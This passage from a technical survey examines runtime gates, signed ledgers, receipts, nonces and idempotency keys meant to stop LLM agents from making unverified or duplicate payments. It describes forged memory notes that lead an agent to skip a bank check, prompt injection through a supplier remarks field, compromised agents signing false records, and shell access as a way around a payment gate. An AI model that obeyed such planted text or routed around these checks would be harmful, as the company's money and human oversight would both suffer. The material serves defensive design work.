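- Exact: the runtime has established that E is complete, and E = A.
- Diverged: E is complete, but E ≠ A.
- Indeterminate: the runtime can't establish that it has observed every relevant change.

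For a database, EffectMatch runs the command inside a transaction so that it can inspect the changes before making them permanent. It commits the changes only if they exactly match the expected ones, and otherwise undoes them all. The agent supplies neither the list of expected changes nor the list of actual changes, because it would then be checking its own work.

Zhang and colleagues introduced faults, such as missing, duplicated or altered changes, and counted how many wrong results each method saved. In the database tasks, the "ordinary safeguard" was a set of rules for inspecting the proposed command. In the business tasks (shopping, customer support and travel), the safeguard discarded a run if a tool reported an error.

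| Tasks | No safeguard: wrong results saved | Ordinary safeguard: wrong results saved | EffectMatch: wrong results saved | EffectMatch: fault-free runs saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 database tasks | 27 | 27 | 0 | 9 of 9 |
| 12 business tasks | 117 | 117 | 0 | 36 of 36 |
| 206 business tasks | 492 | 276 | 0 | 618 of 618 |

The smaller sets provide stronger evidence because the researchers worked out the correct results from the requests and business rules before running anything. For the 206 tasks, they used the saved results of earlier fault-free runs instead. The 206-task test shows that the comparison works when someone supplies the right answer, but not how easily a company could produce that answer for each new task.

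Another test shows why reviewing a command before it runs is not enough. It used 38 pairs of cases that looked identical before execution, but one case in each pair had a hidden side effect. GPT-5.6 Sol approved both cases in eight pairs and blocked both in the other 30, so it let through eight harmful cases and blocked 30 harmless ones. No reviewer with the same information could have told the two cases in a pair apart, but checking the results afterwards did so for all 38 pairs.

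In tests with live agents, three agent set-ups using EffectMatch saved the correct result in 51 of 54 runs. The other three runs succeeded after the researchers corrected how the software finished a task. In a separate test, EffectMatch added a median of about one millisecond per task, excluding model calls and network delays.

A bank transfer is harder to protect because the runtime usually can't inspect it before it becomes final. For these services, EffectMatch restricts the request and checks the outcome afterwards. If the outcome doesn't match the request, it blocks the steps that follow, but it can't recover the money. It also can't detect a mistaken approval. If the manager approves $500 to the fraudster's account and the bank sends it there, EffectMatch finds no mismatch.

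### Claims from other agents

Suppose the invoice agent receives the message "S2 is approved" from an approvals agent. The runtime can record the message as evidence that the approvals agent sent it, but must not create an entry for S2 on that basis. Creating the entry requires a receipt from the component that obtained the approval, such as the page where the finance manager logs in and clicks a button.

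The runtime must verify that receipt, including the invoice, amount and account it covers, before adding the entry. *aiAuthZ* (2026) takes a related approach to users' instructions. It attaches an HMAC, a single-use number and a time limit to each message, so that permission for a tool call comes from the latest verified human message and not from text the model has read. Wang distinguishes an approval that could have stopped the action from one that the system merely recorded afterwards, and only the first kind satisfies S2.

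When a subagent does S1, its result likewise counts only with a receipt from the code that queried the register. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also recommends recording what passes between agents: the task, the origins of the subagent's input, its permissions and the result it returns. If the account number is false, investigators can then trace where it entered.

*Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu et al., 2025) extends such tracing to whole chains of agents. Each agent signs its own events and sends them to a shared log. For each earlier event, a recipient then checks that the signature belongs to the named agent or person, that the log contains the event, and that the event correctly points to the one before it. If any check fails, the recipient refuses to continue.

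The log uses a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries, then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. Proving that a log of a million entries contains a given one takes only about 20 hashes. Malkapuram and colleagues present the design without experiments, so its overhead in practice is unknown.

The paper's main example is a US government security review, in which officials sign their own approvals and each approval points to the evidence it covers. The finance manager's approval could point to the S1 entry in the same way. But in the paper's general event format, an agent signs an event labelled "approve_invoice". If a company treated that event as S2, a compromised agent could approve invoices by itself, and all three lineage checks would pass.

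### What a compromised agent can still record

Some systems where agents share their experience also use signatures. In *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks*, Li, Chen and Li (2026) study a repository that collects records of complete runs, called trajectories, and turns them into reusable workflows. An attacker who controls the repository could remove the bank check (S1) from the workflow for paying suppliers, and every agent that downloaded the workflow would skip that step.

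In this defence, each agent signs its trajectories before uploading them. An agent that downloads a workflow also downloads signed trajectories for the steps it is about to take, verifies the signatures and compares the workflow with the trajectories. It accepts a step only if the order and the recorded operations agree and a large enough share of the trajectories supports the step. A language model judges whether the meanings match. If the genuine trajectories all include S1, the comparison should reveal a workflow that omits it.

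In tests on mathematics, programming and fact-checking problems, altered workflows reduced agents' accuracy by up to 73.16 percentage points. The defence detected 79.97% of the altered workflows on average, but it also rejected about 15% of the valid ones. The agents used small models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and made no payments, so these rates may not carry over to the invoice agent. Even if they do, a defence that misses one altered workflow in five would be a poor substitute for a fixed rule that S3 requires S1.

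As with signed memory notes, the signatures stop the repository from altering a trajectory unnoticed but don't stop a compromised agent from signing a false one. Li and colleagues therefore assume that most contributors are honest, and filter out trajectories that disagree with the others. The filter was 92.78% accurate on test data in which 90% of the trajectories were valid, but a filter that accepted everything would have scored 90%. The researchers acknowledge that a larger group of compromised agents could submit false trajectories that agree with one another.

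For invoice 4471, a compromised agent with its own signing key could falsely sign for S1, leave out an action, or run a real lookup for the wrong supplier and describe it misleadingly. It couldn't sign as the finance manager or alter another component's entries without detection.

The company can reduce the damage by accepting each key only for the actions its holder carries out. The approvals agent's key could then authenticate a message but not create an S2 entry, and the register connector could record lookups but not payments. An attacker who compromised the connector could still record a match for every supplier.

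## Checking the record before each action

Before allowing a payment, the gate must determine which ledger entries count as evidence for it and what to do if an entry is missing.

### The gate as an algorithm

Suppose the agent proposes S3: pay $500 for invoice 4471 to the account ending 0192. The gate works through these steps:

1. Convert the proposal into fixed fields (tool, invoice, amount, account), and refuse it if the tool or any field is unknown.
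2. Look up the tool's conditions in the company's settings. S3 requires S1 and S2, and forbids an earlier S3.
3. Verify the chain of codes that protects the ledger. If verification fails, put the invoice on hold.
4. For each required step, look for an entry about this invoice and this account, with an acceptable result, an authorized writer and a recent enough time. For S2, the amount must match too.
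5. Look for any entry showing that the runtime has already permitted a payment for this invoice.
6. If step 4 finds everything and step 5 finds nothing, write the "permitted" entry and send the payment, using the fields from step 1.
7. Otherwise, refuse the payment, or run the missing step and return to step 3.

As a formula, the gate allows action a only if

V(L) ∧ [∀p ∈ R(a): ∃e ∈ L with M(e, p, a)] ∧ [∀q ∈ F(a): no e ∈ L with N(e, q, a)]

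V(L) means that the ledger L passes verification. R(a) is the set of steps that a requires, and F(a) is the set that must not have happened yet. M and N, the rules for matching an entry e to a step, have to differ. M should be strict, because checking one account doesn't verify another. N should be looser and compare only the invoice number. If N also compared accounts, it would miss an earlier payment to a different account, and the gate would let the company pay the invoice again.

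No step in this procedure reads the agent's memory or asks a model for a judgement. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a gate of this kind that runs immediately before the side effect. It rejects unknown fields and accepts approval values only from trusted approval records, so a copied word such as "approved" cannot fill an approval field. In 400 test episodes on code repositories, no unauthorized call got through, but the agents safely completed only 231 tasks, so blocking bad actions does not ensure that the work gets done.

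The conditions in step 2 must also stay fixed while the agent works. *PRIME* (2026), a system that makes agents support their conclusions with evidence, records a hash of its requirements before it allows any checks. The agent therefore cannot rewrite the requirements in response to a failed check.

### A forged note and a genuine entry for the wrong account

Suppose an attacker has planted a note in the agent's memory saying that the bank details for invoice 4471 passed their check this morning. The agent believes it and proposes S3. The gate finds no entry for S1, so it runs the register lookup itself, which is the only extra work the note causes. If the account in the register differs from the one on the invoice, the gate puts the invoice on hold. If the accounts match, the runtime records S1, and the gate then finds that S2 is missing and asks the finance manager.

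A genuine entry is harder to handle. On Monday the runtime checks invoice 4471 against the register, finds that both list the account ending 0192, and records a match. On Tuesday a fraudster sends a "corrected" invoice 4471 with an account ending 7730. The agent correctly remembers Monday's check and proposes to pay the new account. The ledger is intact and contains a real S1 entry for this invoice, so only comparing the account numbers stops the payment. The gate checks the register again, finds that it still lists 0192, and puts the invoice on hold.

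A model can't be relied on to make that comparison. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a real, unaltered tool result reaches the wrong task. In one example, an agent that has to cancel order 2941 receives the status of order 1837 and cancels 1837 instead. The tests covered eight models in three agent frameworks on seven kinds of work, with ten trials of each combination. On average, 64.9% of trials ended with a wrong change to the stored data.

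The model mattered far more than the framework. Claude Opus 5 had an average error rate of 1.9%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 96.7%. In the banking tasks, four of the eight models made the wrong change every time in all three frameworks. Even a company using Opus 5 has reason to keep the comparison, because ten trials per combination can't rule out an occasional failure, and one failure is enough to lose the money. Checks in the runtime eliminated the wrong changes in the settings where Zhi and colleagues tried them, and still allowed legitimate recovery after interruptions.

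### Proof-of-Execution Memory

Rahman and Kim's defence, Proof-of-Execution Memory (PoEM), provides the most direct experimental support for this approach. Its trust boundary includes the code that carries out actions, the ledger, and the check that compares the two, but not the agent's memory.

When the agent decides to skip a safety step, the check first verifies the ledger's chain of HMACs, then looks for an entry that matches both the step and its subject, such as a data source. The runtime treats a tampered ledger as no evidence, so it performs the step, as it does when the entry is missing.

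Rahman and Kim tested PoEM on the same three models and in the same three scenarios as the memory filters. One agent had to validate a source before adding a medical record, another had to verify a claim before answering a question, and the third had to get the user's confirmation before a purchase. They used five versions of the reworded forgeries that had defeated the memory filter SENTINEL and ran each version 20 times per scenario, for a total of 300 attacks on each model. None succeeded, and the 95% confidence interval for each model's attack success rate is 0% to 1.3%.

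That upper bound allows for chance in repeated trials of these attacks, but not for an attacker who steals the key or uses an action that the check doesn't cover. If the assumptions hold, the result follows almost directly from the design, because ordinary code overrides the model's decision whatever the note contains. The trials mainly confirm that the software works as described.

The finding about legitimate work is more informative, because a poorly designed check could easily have blocked such work. With the same genuine notes that SENTINEL had partly rejected, PoEM never denied a skip that the ledger supported, in any of the nine combinations of model and scenario. In one combination, the agent skipped 59 times out of 60 with PoEM and 58 without it, a difference due to random variation in the model's output.

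The simplified version described earlier let through the forged entry and the entry about another subject, which shows that PoEM needs both the chain verification and the subject match. Rahman and Kim also tried notes that described a source as exempt from validation. Such notes could never have a matching entry, because they don't record that the step took place. Both versions block them because they respond to the agent's decision to skip validation, whatever the reason for it. In a test with five such notes, none succeeded against PoEM and all succeeded against SENTINEL.

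For invoice 4471, PoEM's subject would have to include the account as well as the invoice number. If the subject were only the invoice number, Monday's entry would justify a payment to Tuesday's account.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. With 1,000 entries, the check took 1.46 milliseconds, about 0.12% of the time one call to GPT-4o-mini takes. The runtime verifies the whole chain each time, so the check slows as the ledger grows, reaching 150 milliseconds at 100,000 entries. Rahman and Kim suggest remembering the last verified entry and checking only what follows it. They kept the ledger in the computer's working memory, so their figures exclude the time needed to save entries to disk and handle several writers at once.

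All these results come from an unreviewed preprint. A test on a real LangChain agent gave the same result but covered only two scenarios, with three trials each. Rahman and Kim acknowledge that PoEM's guarantee fails if the attacker obtains the HMAC key or can call the code that writes genuine entries.

### Requiring proof from the previous step

PoEM determines whether an agent may skip a step. A payment tool can instead require proof of the earlier steps each time it is called. This catches an agent that proposes S3 without ever mentioning S1.

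*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) builds this into "authenticated context". Context here means the application's stored state, which only the named user or agent that owns it can update. When a tool finishes, it signs its result, and the runtime stores an attestation, a signed proof that the operation took place. A policy can then require that step B runs only if step A's attestation exists. S3 would require attestations for the bank check and the manager's approval, and the code guarding the payment tool would refuse any call without them.

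A hash chain like the ledger's protects the history of operations. Each request also includes the context's current sequence number, which rises after every operation. If the agent prepared a payment request before the runtime recorded a changed invoice, its number would be out of date and the tool would reject the request. A change outside the context, such as an edit to the supplier register, doesn't raise the number.

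Rajagopalan and Rao's companion paper, *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), adds a policy language in which administrators write such requirements. Combining policies can never add permissions or remove required attestations, so a team's policy could add a delivery check for S3 but couldn't remove the bank check that the company's policy requires. However, a missing policy adds no restrictions, so if nobody writes down that S3 requires S1, the signatures will all be valid and the unchecked payment will go through. Santos-Grueiro's gate instead rejects anything its policy fails to classify, which is safer for payments but will stop legitimate work whenever a developer forgets a field.

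The published examples also name attestations by operation, such as "data anonymized". If one session handles several invoices, an attestation named only "bank details checked" that was issued for invoice 4470 could be accepted for a different invoice. To prevent this, the company would have to include the invoice and account in the requirement.

The evidence for both systems is thin. The first paper claims 100% detection with no false alarms across six categories of attack, but the full evaluation is in appendices promised on acceptance. The companion paper claims the same result on 174 test cases. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform both papers build on. The logic of requiring a signed predecessor is sound regardless of these figures, but independent tests would be needed to show how well the software implements it.

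A system can also check for proof too late to prevent harm. In *ElephantBroker*, a memory system for agents (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026), the agent reports which steps it has completed and may attach proofs. A gate prevents the procedure from being marked complete until every mandatory proof is present, such as a receipt from an outside system or a supervisor's sign-off. This is much stronger than a "mark as done" button. But if the invoice procedure had only this gate, the agent could pay at S3 without the bank check, and the gate would detect the missing proof only after the money had gone. The system's more than 2,200 software tests check that its parts work as designed, but don't measure its resistance to attack.

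### Showing the ledger to the model

In the gates described so far, only the runtime uses the ledger. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) also shows it to the model. Its agents handle customer service, where the usual problem is that an agent looks up the right record but later acts in a way that contradicts it.

Unlike an append-only ledger, LedgerAgent's ledger holds the current version of each record, such as the user's account or a particular order, under a fixed address. Only successful read calls update it, so after the agent changes an order, it has to read the order again before the new state appears in the ledger. Uddin and colleagues call this rule "observe-not-assume". Before each model call, the runtime adds the full ledger to the prompt, alongside the conversation.

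When the agent proposes a change, the gate tests it against 28 rules that developers have written as code for airline, retail and telecom tasks. The gate can allow the change, block it, or send it back to the model with the reason. In one retail run, a customer asked for a refund of $989.70 to her Mastercard, and the agent agreed and submitted the call. The order's stored payment history showed that she had paid with a gift card, so the gate sent the call back with the permitted method. The agent explained this to her, she accepted, and the second call went through.

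The table compares the success rates of ordinary agents and LedgerAgent on tasks with simulated customers. Each cell gives the ordinary agent's percentage first, then LedgerAgent's. The stricter measure, "All four", counts a task as a success only if the agent completes it in each of four separate trials.

| Model and measure | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Telehealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, one trial | 69.0 → 74.0 | 57.5 → 70.6 | 90.8 → 76.5 | 15.0 → 25.0 |
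| Kimi K2.5, all four | 44.0 → 52.0 | 24.6 → 41.2 | 71.9 → 64.0 | 10.0 → 15.8 |
| GLM-5, one trial | 66.5 → 76.0 | 61.0 → 67.1 | 80.3 → 75.9 | 20.0 → 27.5 |
| GLM-5, all four | 40.0 → 56.0 | 26.3 → 35.1 | 50.9 → 62.3 | 15.8 → 10.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5, one trial | 61.5 → 63.0 | 33.6 → 58.1 | 81.8 → 74.8 | 18.8 → 28.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5, all four | 36.0 → 40.0 | 7.0 → 21.1 | 53.5 → 58.8 | 5.0 → 15.0 |

The retail tasks improved most. On the telecom tasks, single-trial success fell for all three models, by 4.4 to 14.3 percentage points, a drop hidden by the paper's averages. The telecom customer can also change the account, so a ledger entry may be out of date by the next turn. That might explain part of the fall, but Uddin and colleagues don't test it. The telehealth tasks had no gate, so any improvement came from the displayed ledger alone. With only 20 of these tasks, however, each one changes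 the success rate by five percentage points.

Over 70% of LedgerAgent's remaining failures were required actions the agent never took. A gate can't fix these because it only checks actions the agent proposes. It can still improve task success as well as safety. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that simple checks before each change raised success rates on a similar benchmark, because some wrong changes silently corrupt the data and make the task impossible to finish.

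These tests included no attacks on LedgerAgent, and its display creates an opening for prompt injection. The system stores each successful reply whole and prints it in the prompt. If suppliers can edit a remarks field in the register, the lookup for S1 would copy an attacker's remarks into the ledger, and the model would see them on every turn under an official-looking heading. An ordinary tool result would give the attacker less exposure, because it moves further back as the conversation grows.

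These remarks would not affect the gate's decision on S3, but they could still steer the agent towards an action that no rule covers. The remedy is to show the model only values that the runtime has produced or checked itself. For example, the ledger entry "S1, invoice 4471, match, 10:42" contains only a step number, an invoice number, a result limited to "match" or "no match", and a time, so it cannot carry an instruction. In Santos-Grueiro's similar system, trusted code can release a narrow, validated value from outside text for one specific purpose, and any free text that the system copies remains marked as untrusted.

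### Routes around the gate

A gate protects only the actions that pass through it. If the company guards the payment tool but not the refund tool, an attacker can aim for a refund. Similarly, if the tool that edits the supplier register is unguarded, an agent can change the supplier's account there, then run a genuine S1 and get a match.

An agent can often achieve the same effect through several tools. *Metis* (2026), a system that controls agents' tool calls, cites a study of Claude Code's permission gate in which tools with different checks could produce equivalent effects, and concludes that a gate should report which routes it covers. These routes can be hard to count. *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts such checks inside an operating system, originally claimed that all 123 of its routes passed through the gate, but its revised version withdraws the claim and lists six that did not.

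Shell access, the ability to run commands on the computer, is the widest gap. An agent that has it and can find the bank's login details can send the payment request itself. No call to the payment tool reaches the gate, so the ledger gets no entry. Inspecting the commands offers limited protection because a command can start a program that does something else. Santos-Grueiro assumes that a command could have any effect, and refuses it unless a validator has authorized the exact effect.

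It is better to give the agent no way to bypass the gate. The company can keep the bank's login details in a separate process that only the gate can call. The operating system can then force network traffic from the agent's tools through the gate. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) recommends this over wrapping each tool in a check, since a single unwrapped tool would let the agent avoid the checks. Network rules don't cover files or memory that programs share, so those need separate restrictions. The simplest protection for the invoice agent may be to give it no shell.

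### Evidence that has expired

PoEM accepts a past check for its subject indefinitely, and Rahman and Kim say that data which can change needs an expiry or revalidation rule. An S1 entry from March shows only that the accounts matched then. If the supplier changes banks in April, the entry is still genuine and its codes are still valid, so PoEM would still accept it.

*EA-Graph* (2026), a memory for coding agents, separately records how good the evidence for each fact is and whether the source has changed since. Even a well-proven fact is stale if its source has changed, and the system refuses to answer from it until someone rebuilds it, rather than attaching a warning and letting the agent carry on. Tests by Zhi and colleagues support that choice. Explicit cues about validity made models misuse old results less often, but only checks in the runtime eliminated the errors.

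For S1, the entry should expire when the invoice or the register entry changes, and also after a short fixed period in case the runtime misses a change. A lookup is quick, so the gate might as well repeat it just before every payment. The manager's approval should last longer, because each renewal takes her time and she could start approving without reading if she gets too many requests. As in the state machine, a change to the amount or the account still cancels the approval.

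Even a recent approval can be out of date by the time the agent acts. *Approved Too Late* (2026) studies automated systems in which a language model approves an action, but the system's state changes before the action takes place. To separate this problem from bad judgement, the researchers replaced the model's verdict with the correct answer at the time of the check. Even these correct approvals could be wrong by the time they were used. For a payment, the runtime should therefore send the exact values that the gate checked, immediately after the check, and never let the agent re-enter them.

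### When the record is missing

When a step's record is missing, PoEM always performs the step. That suits safety checks, since an unnecessary check does little harm. If a developer applied the same rule to S3, the agent would pay the supplier another $500 whenever the record of the payment was lost or damaged.

The gate therefore needs a different default for each step:

| What the gate can't find | What it should do | Cost if the step had already happened |
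|---|---|---|
| A current S1 entry | Run the register lookup | A second lookup |
| A current S2 entry | Ask the finance manager and wait | One extra message to her |
| Any S3 entry, in a ledger it has verified as intact and complete | Pay, if S1 and S2 are current | None expected, since the runtime writes an entry before it pays |
| A reliable answer about S3, because the ledger is damaged or a payment has no recorded outcome | Hold the invoice and ask the bank | A delay |
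| An S4 entry | Look for the receipt in the document store, then file it if it isn't there | One extra search |

Systems built for other purposes already implement parts of this table. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a voice assistant for cars with a "gather-before-act" gate. If a rule depends on something the assistant has never observed, the gate requires it to make the observation first, always through a read-only call. *PRIME* can run the missing checks itself once the agent stops working. Running the checks automatically seems right for S1, because leaving the lookup to the agent gives it another chance to forget, and the gate already has the supplier and account to look up.

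For actions that change something, the gate in *AGATE* (2026) requires a person's approval if the action would repeat an earlier effect or if the gate can't establish that the action is authorized. If nobody is available, the gate refuses the action and keeps the request for an operator to review. Holding an invoice overnight is inconvenient, but the company can still pay it in the morning.

The difficult entry in the table is the absence of S3. The gate requires evidence that S1 happened, so an attacker who deletes the S1 entry only causes another lookup. But the gate also requires evidence that S3 did not happen, and a missing entry in a damaged ledger doesn't prove that. If an attacker deletes the S3 entry and the gate assumes no payment was made, the agent pays again. The gate may treat a missing payment entry as an unpaid invoice only when it can establish that the ledger is complete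 up to the present, which a valid chain alone does not show.

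## Stopping an action from being carried out twice

Even with a complete ledger, a company could pay invoice 4471 twice. The gate looks for an earlier payment and then writes a "permitted" entry. If two copies of the agent propose S3 at the same moment, the gate may check both proposals before it writes either entry, and both payments go out. If the bank's reply is lost, the ledger shows that the runtime sent the payment but not whether the bank carried it out, so the company can't tell whether to send it again.

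Engineers handle repeated actions with nonces, which limit how often anyone can use a permission, and idempotency keys, which limit how often a service acts on a request. Both techniques are older than LLM agents.

### Nonces and idempotency keys

A nonce is a value that a system accepts only once. Suppose the finance manager approves the $500 payment and the runtime issues a token, a signed permission containing the nonce 83f2. Before paying, the payment tool verifies the signature and looks for 83f2 in its nonce store, the durable list of nonces already used. If 83f2 isn't there, the tool adds it and pays. If someone copies the token and presents it later, the tool refuses it, although the signature is still valid.

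*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, first posted in August 2026, includes a test of tokens like this. In each of 452 attempts, a model used a token and the test immediately presented it to the same issuer again. The issuer refused it every time. The whole test took place in one continuous run of the program, so the result shows that the check works while the program still has its record of used nonces. A program that kept this record only in working memory would lose it in a crash, and would then accept any used token that hadn't expired.

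*PACE* (2026), a system for controlling agents' tool calls, requires a stronger store. The component that carries out the call keeps its own record of used tokens, which survives a restart. It updates this record by compare-and-swap, an indivisible operation that changes a stored value only if it still matches the expected old value. Without this, someone could present the token again while the first call was still running. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a design for robots, warns that restoring an old copy of the store could make used tokens valid again, so the company must never do this.

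The runtime sends an idempotency key with the request to the service that carries out the action. For a payment, the bank saves the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the bank returns the saved result and moves no money. The payments company Stripe also compares the details of the two requests and returns an error if they differ, which prevents a developer from accidentally reusing a key for another payment.

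| Event | Nonce store | Idempotency key |
|---|---|---|
| Someone presents a used token again | The tool refuses it | No help if the new request has a new key |
| The network delivers one request to the bank twice | No help, because the tool has already accepted the token | The bank pays once |
| The reply gets lost and the runtime resends the request | The tool refuses the used token, and the outcome stays unknown | The bank returns the first result |
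| The agent gets a new token and a new key for the same payment | The tool accepts the new token | The bank pays again |

### One confirmation and two payments

The last row of the table can happen without anyone stealing or forging anything:

1. The finance manager confirms one payment of $500 for invoice 4471.
2. The issuer, the part of the runtime that creates tokens, creates the single-use token z₁.
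3. The payment tool accepts z₁, and the bank sends the $500.
4. The bank's acknowledgement gets lost, so the agent's context shows only a timeout.
5. The agent asks to make the payment again. The issuer keeps track of tokens but not of the manager's decision, so it creates a new token, z₂.
6. The nonce store has no entry for z₂. The tool accepts it, and the bank sends another $500.

Both tokens are genuine, and the agent used each once. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this failure semantic replay, which means using an authorization more often than the user allowed, whether or not any token is reused. An attacker could encourage it by making a successful payment look like a failure in the agent's context.

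To measure how often agents repeat a request when an action's outcome is uncertain, the researchers tested three model families on 282 high-risk actions, each with four kinds of uncertain outcome. They ran every combination three times, for 10,152 trajectories. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 of them, or 39.8%. The rate was 58.0% after a lost acknowledgement, 46.0% after a timeout, 31.0% after an ambiguous result and 24.0% after a delegation or restart. A baseline issuer that tracked only token identifiers created a new token for every repeat request.

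The 40% repeat rate comes from an experiment in which every trajectory included an uncertain outcome, so the rate for ordinary payments is lower. But timeouts are common enough that a company paying thousands of invoices should expect some repeat requests.

### Looking before paying again

An agent could avoid many repeats by asking the bank whether the first payment went through. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works in 25,930 episodes with nine models and six simulated services, including billing and email. When the acknowledgement was lost, six frontier models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked whether it had gone through before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%.

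The 0.5% is not directly comparable with the 58.0% above, because Xu and colleagues counted proposals, whereas Li counted duplicates that took effect. Li's instructions also told the agents to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% across six models on the kinds of failure that a lookup can resolve.

Checking whether an action has already been carried out doesn't prevent a duplicate if the first request is still on its way. Suppose an agent checks the account while its payment request is waiting in a queue at the bank. It finds no payment, just as it would if the request had never arrived. An agent that pays again when a request is lost will therefore also pay again when the request is only delayed. Li proves that no policy based only on checking can avoid this unless the agent knows the longest time a request may take.

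When a request was still on its way, the frontier models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating the action still caused a duplicate, mostly because they were waiting for the lookup to catch up after the error rather than for the delayed request to arrive.

Waiting longer before checking whether a request took effect works if the delay has a short, known limit. When delayed requests always took effect after 90 seconds, a runtime that waited two minutes before checking reached 99% exactly-once success. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave only 84%, and episodes took nearly 50 simulated minutes on average. Under the same delays, agents with idempotency keys reached 92% in less than a minute.

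Retrying an action can duplicate it, even after a good check. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) found that checking and then retrying if necessary cut duplicate actions from about 42% to 28%, while checking without ever retrying cut them to 20%. According to Li, this study covered one model and two tasks, so the gap between the two methods may not hold elsewhere.

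Li then changed the services so that every non-repeatable action accepted an idempotency key. Agents supplied a key in 98% of episodes without further instruction, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. When the first request was still on its way, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates that still occurred came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or had made a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one. The runtime should therefore create the key itself and replace any key that the model supplies.

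### What the key should identify

To reuse a key, the runtime needs a rule for recognizing that a new proposal is for the same payment as an earlier one. A developer might hash the arguments of the call so that identical calls get identical keys, but this can mistake two separate payments for the same one or fail to recognize a repeated proposal for the same payment.

An agent that retries a payment after a timeout can pay twice. *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (tianpan.co, July 2026) explains that the model writes a new call instead of resending the saved request, and may reword the memo, round a number differently or add a field. Any of these changes gives the request a different hash and therefore a different key, so the bank treats it as a new payment and pays again.

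The opposite failure is a missing payment. If the company pays a $1,000 invoice in two instalments of $500, the two calls may be identical. They would then get the same key, and the bank would treat the second instalment as a repeat of the first. Similarly, a customer who asks Amazon for two identical virtual servers may really want two. Amazon therefore prefers that the caller supply a unique identifier for each intended request, according to a passage from its engineering guidance quoted on the annotation service Hypothesis.

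Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends hashing the workflow's identifier together with the task type and the request body. Including the identifier gives identical payments in different workflows different hashes, but the hash still changes if the model rewords a payment's memo on a retry. The runtime can avoid this by saving the first request and resending it exactly, ignoring whatever the model writes the second time.

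Another approach, from tianpan.co, leaves out the arguments and builds the key from the workflow's identifier, the step and the tool. Step S3 of a given workflow then always has the same key, however the model words the call. But this doesn't prevent the same action from being carried out by two different workflows. If the supplier emails invoice 4471 twice and the runtime starts a workflow for each email, the two payments have different keys and the bank makes both.

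A key can instead come from the manager's confirmation, as in Xu and colleagues' design. Each decision then results in one payment, however many workflows or agents try to act on it.

| Source of the key | The agent rewords its retry | Two intended payments look identical | Invoice 4471 starts a second workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments alone | May pay twice | Pays only one | Pays once if the arguments match exactly |
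| Workflow position | Pays once | Pays both if each has its own step | Pays twice |
| Manager's confirmation | Pays once or refuses the altered call | Pays both if she authorizes both | Pays once unless she confirms again |

If the manager sees the invoice twice and confirms it twice, even the last method allows two payments. The gate's rule of one payment per invoice number would block the second payment, provided that each instalment has its own number. For such cases, tianpan.co suggests comparing the meaning of a proposed call with recent ones and asking for confirmation if the similarity is above about 0.9. That may be useful for emails or support tickets, but two genuine invoices from one supplier can look almost identical, so matching exact invoice numbers is a better test for payments.

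### How CapLease works

Xu and colleagues published CapLease in August 2026. It takes over after a gate has decided that an action is allowed, and limits how many times the agent can use that decision. It first gives each action an identity that doesn't depend on any token:

σ = (user, operation, arguments, resource)

For S3, these would be the finance manager, the operation "send payment", the payment details (invoice 4471, $500, the account ending 0192) and the company bank account the money comes from. Developers write rules for each tool so that equivalent calls, such as "$500" and "500.00 USD", get the same σ. CapLease rejects a call if the rules leave its identity ambiguous.

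σ does not include the session, the task or the calling agent, which CapLease records separately to restrict who may use the authorization. An agent that restarts in a new session therefore cannot use the same confirmation to make a second payment.

The full authorization is

α = (σ, e, b)

where e is the confirmation event and b is the budget. The confirmation event identifies one decision by the manager and ties it to the action she saw on the screen. The budget is the number of times the agent may carry out the action, which is 1 for invoice 4471. If the manager approves two identical instalments together, b is 2, and CapLease creates two slots that the agent can use separately.

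Each slot passes through three states:

1. **Issued.** CapLease checks that the confirmation matches the action and saves a record. The database permits only one record for each pair of σ and e, so a repeat request gets the existing record back and adds nothing to the budget.
2. **Prepared.** Just before the payment, CapLease changes the slot from Issued to Prepared by compare-and-swap. If two copies of the agent try at once, only one succeeds. This closes the gap in the gate described at the start, where two proposals could both pass before either left a trace.
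3. **Committed.** The bank returns a receipt containing the idempotency key. CapLease checks that the key matches and marks the slot as finished.

The key is fixed at the second stage:

k = H(ν ∥ j ∥ tool)

Here H is a hash function, ν is the record's identifier, j is the slot's number, and ∥ means "joined to". Nothing the model writes during a retry can change k.

Now suppose the bank's acknowledgement gets lost again. The slot remains in Prepared, so when the agent asks for another payment, the issuer returns the existing record and the runtime resends the original payment with the same k. If the bank has already paid, it recognizes k and returns the first result. If the original request never reached the bank, the bank pays now. Resending is correct in both cases, so the runtime doesn't have to check which one occurred.

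The manager can withdraw her approval as long as the slot is still Issued. If her cancellation and the agent's attempt to pay arrive together, the ledger orders them and the first takes effect. When the main agent delegates the payment to a subagent, CapLease reserves part of the existing budget for the subagent, so the two agents can't each make the payment.

### The inequality and its assumptions

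Xu and colleagues state the guarantee as a chain of limits:

effects ≤ admissions ≤ issues ≤ budget

Issues are the slots CapLease makes available, admissions are the slots that reach Prepared, and effects are the payments the bank makes. For invoice 4471 the budget is 1, so the chain allows at most one payment. Each part of the chain depends on different assumptions.

| Part | What enforces it | What must be true |
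|---|---|---|
| Issues ≤ budget | One database record for each action and confirmation, with a fixed number of slots | Equivalent calls get the same σ, each decision has one confirmation identifier, and nobody restores an old ledger |
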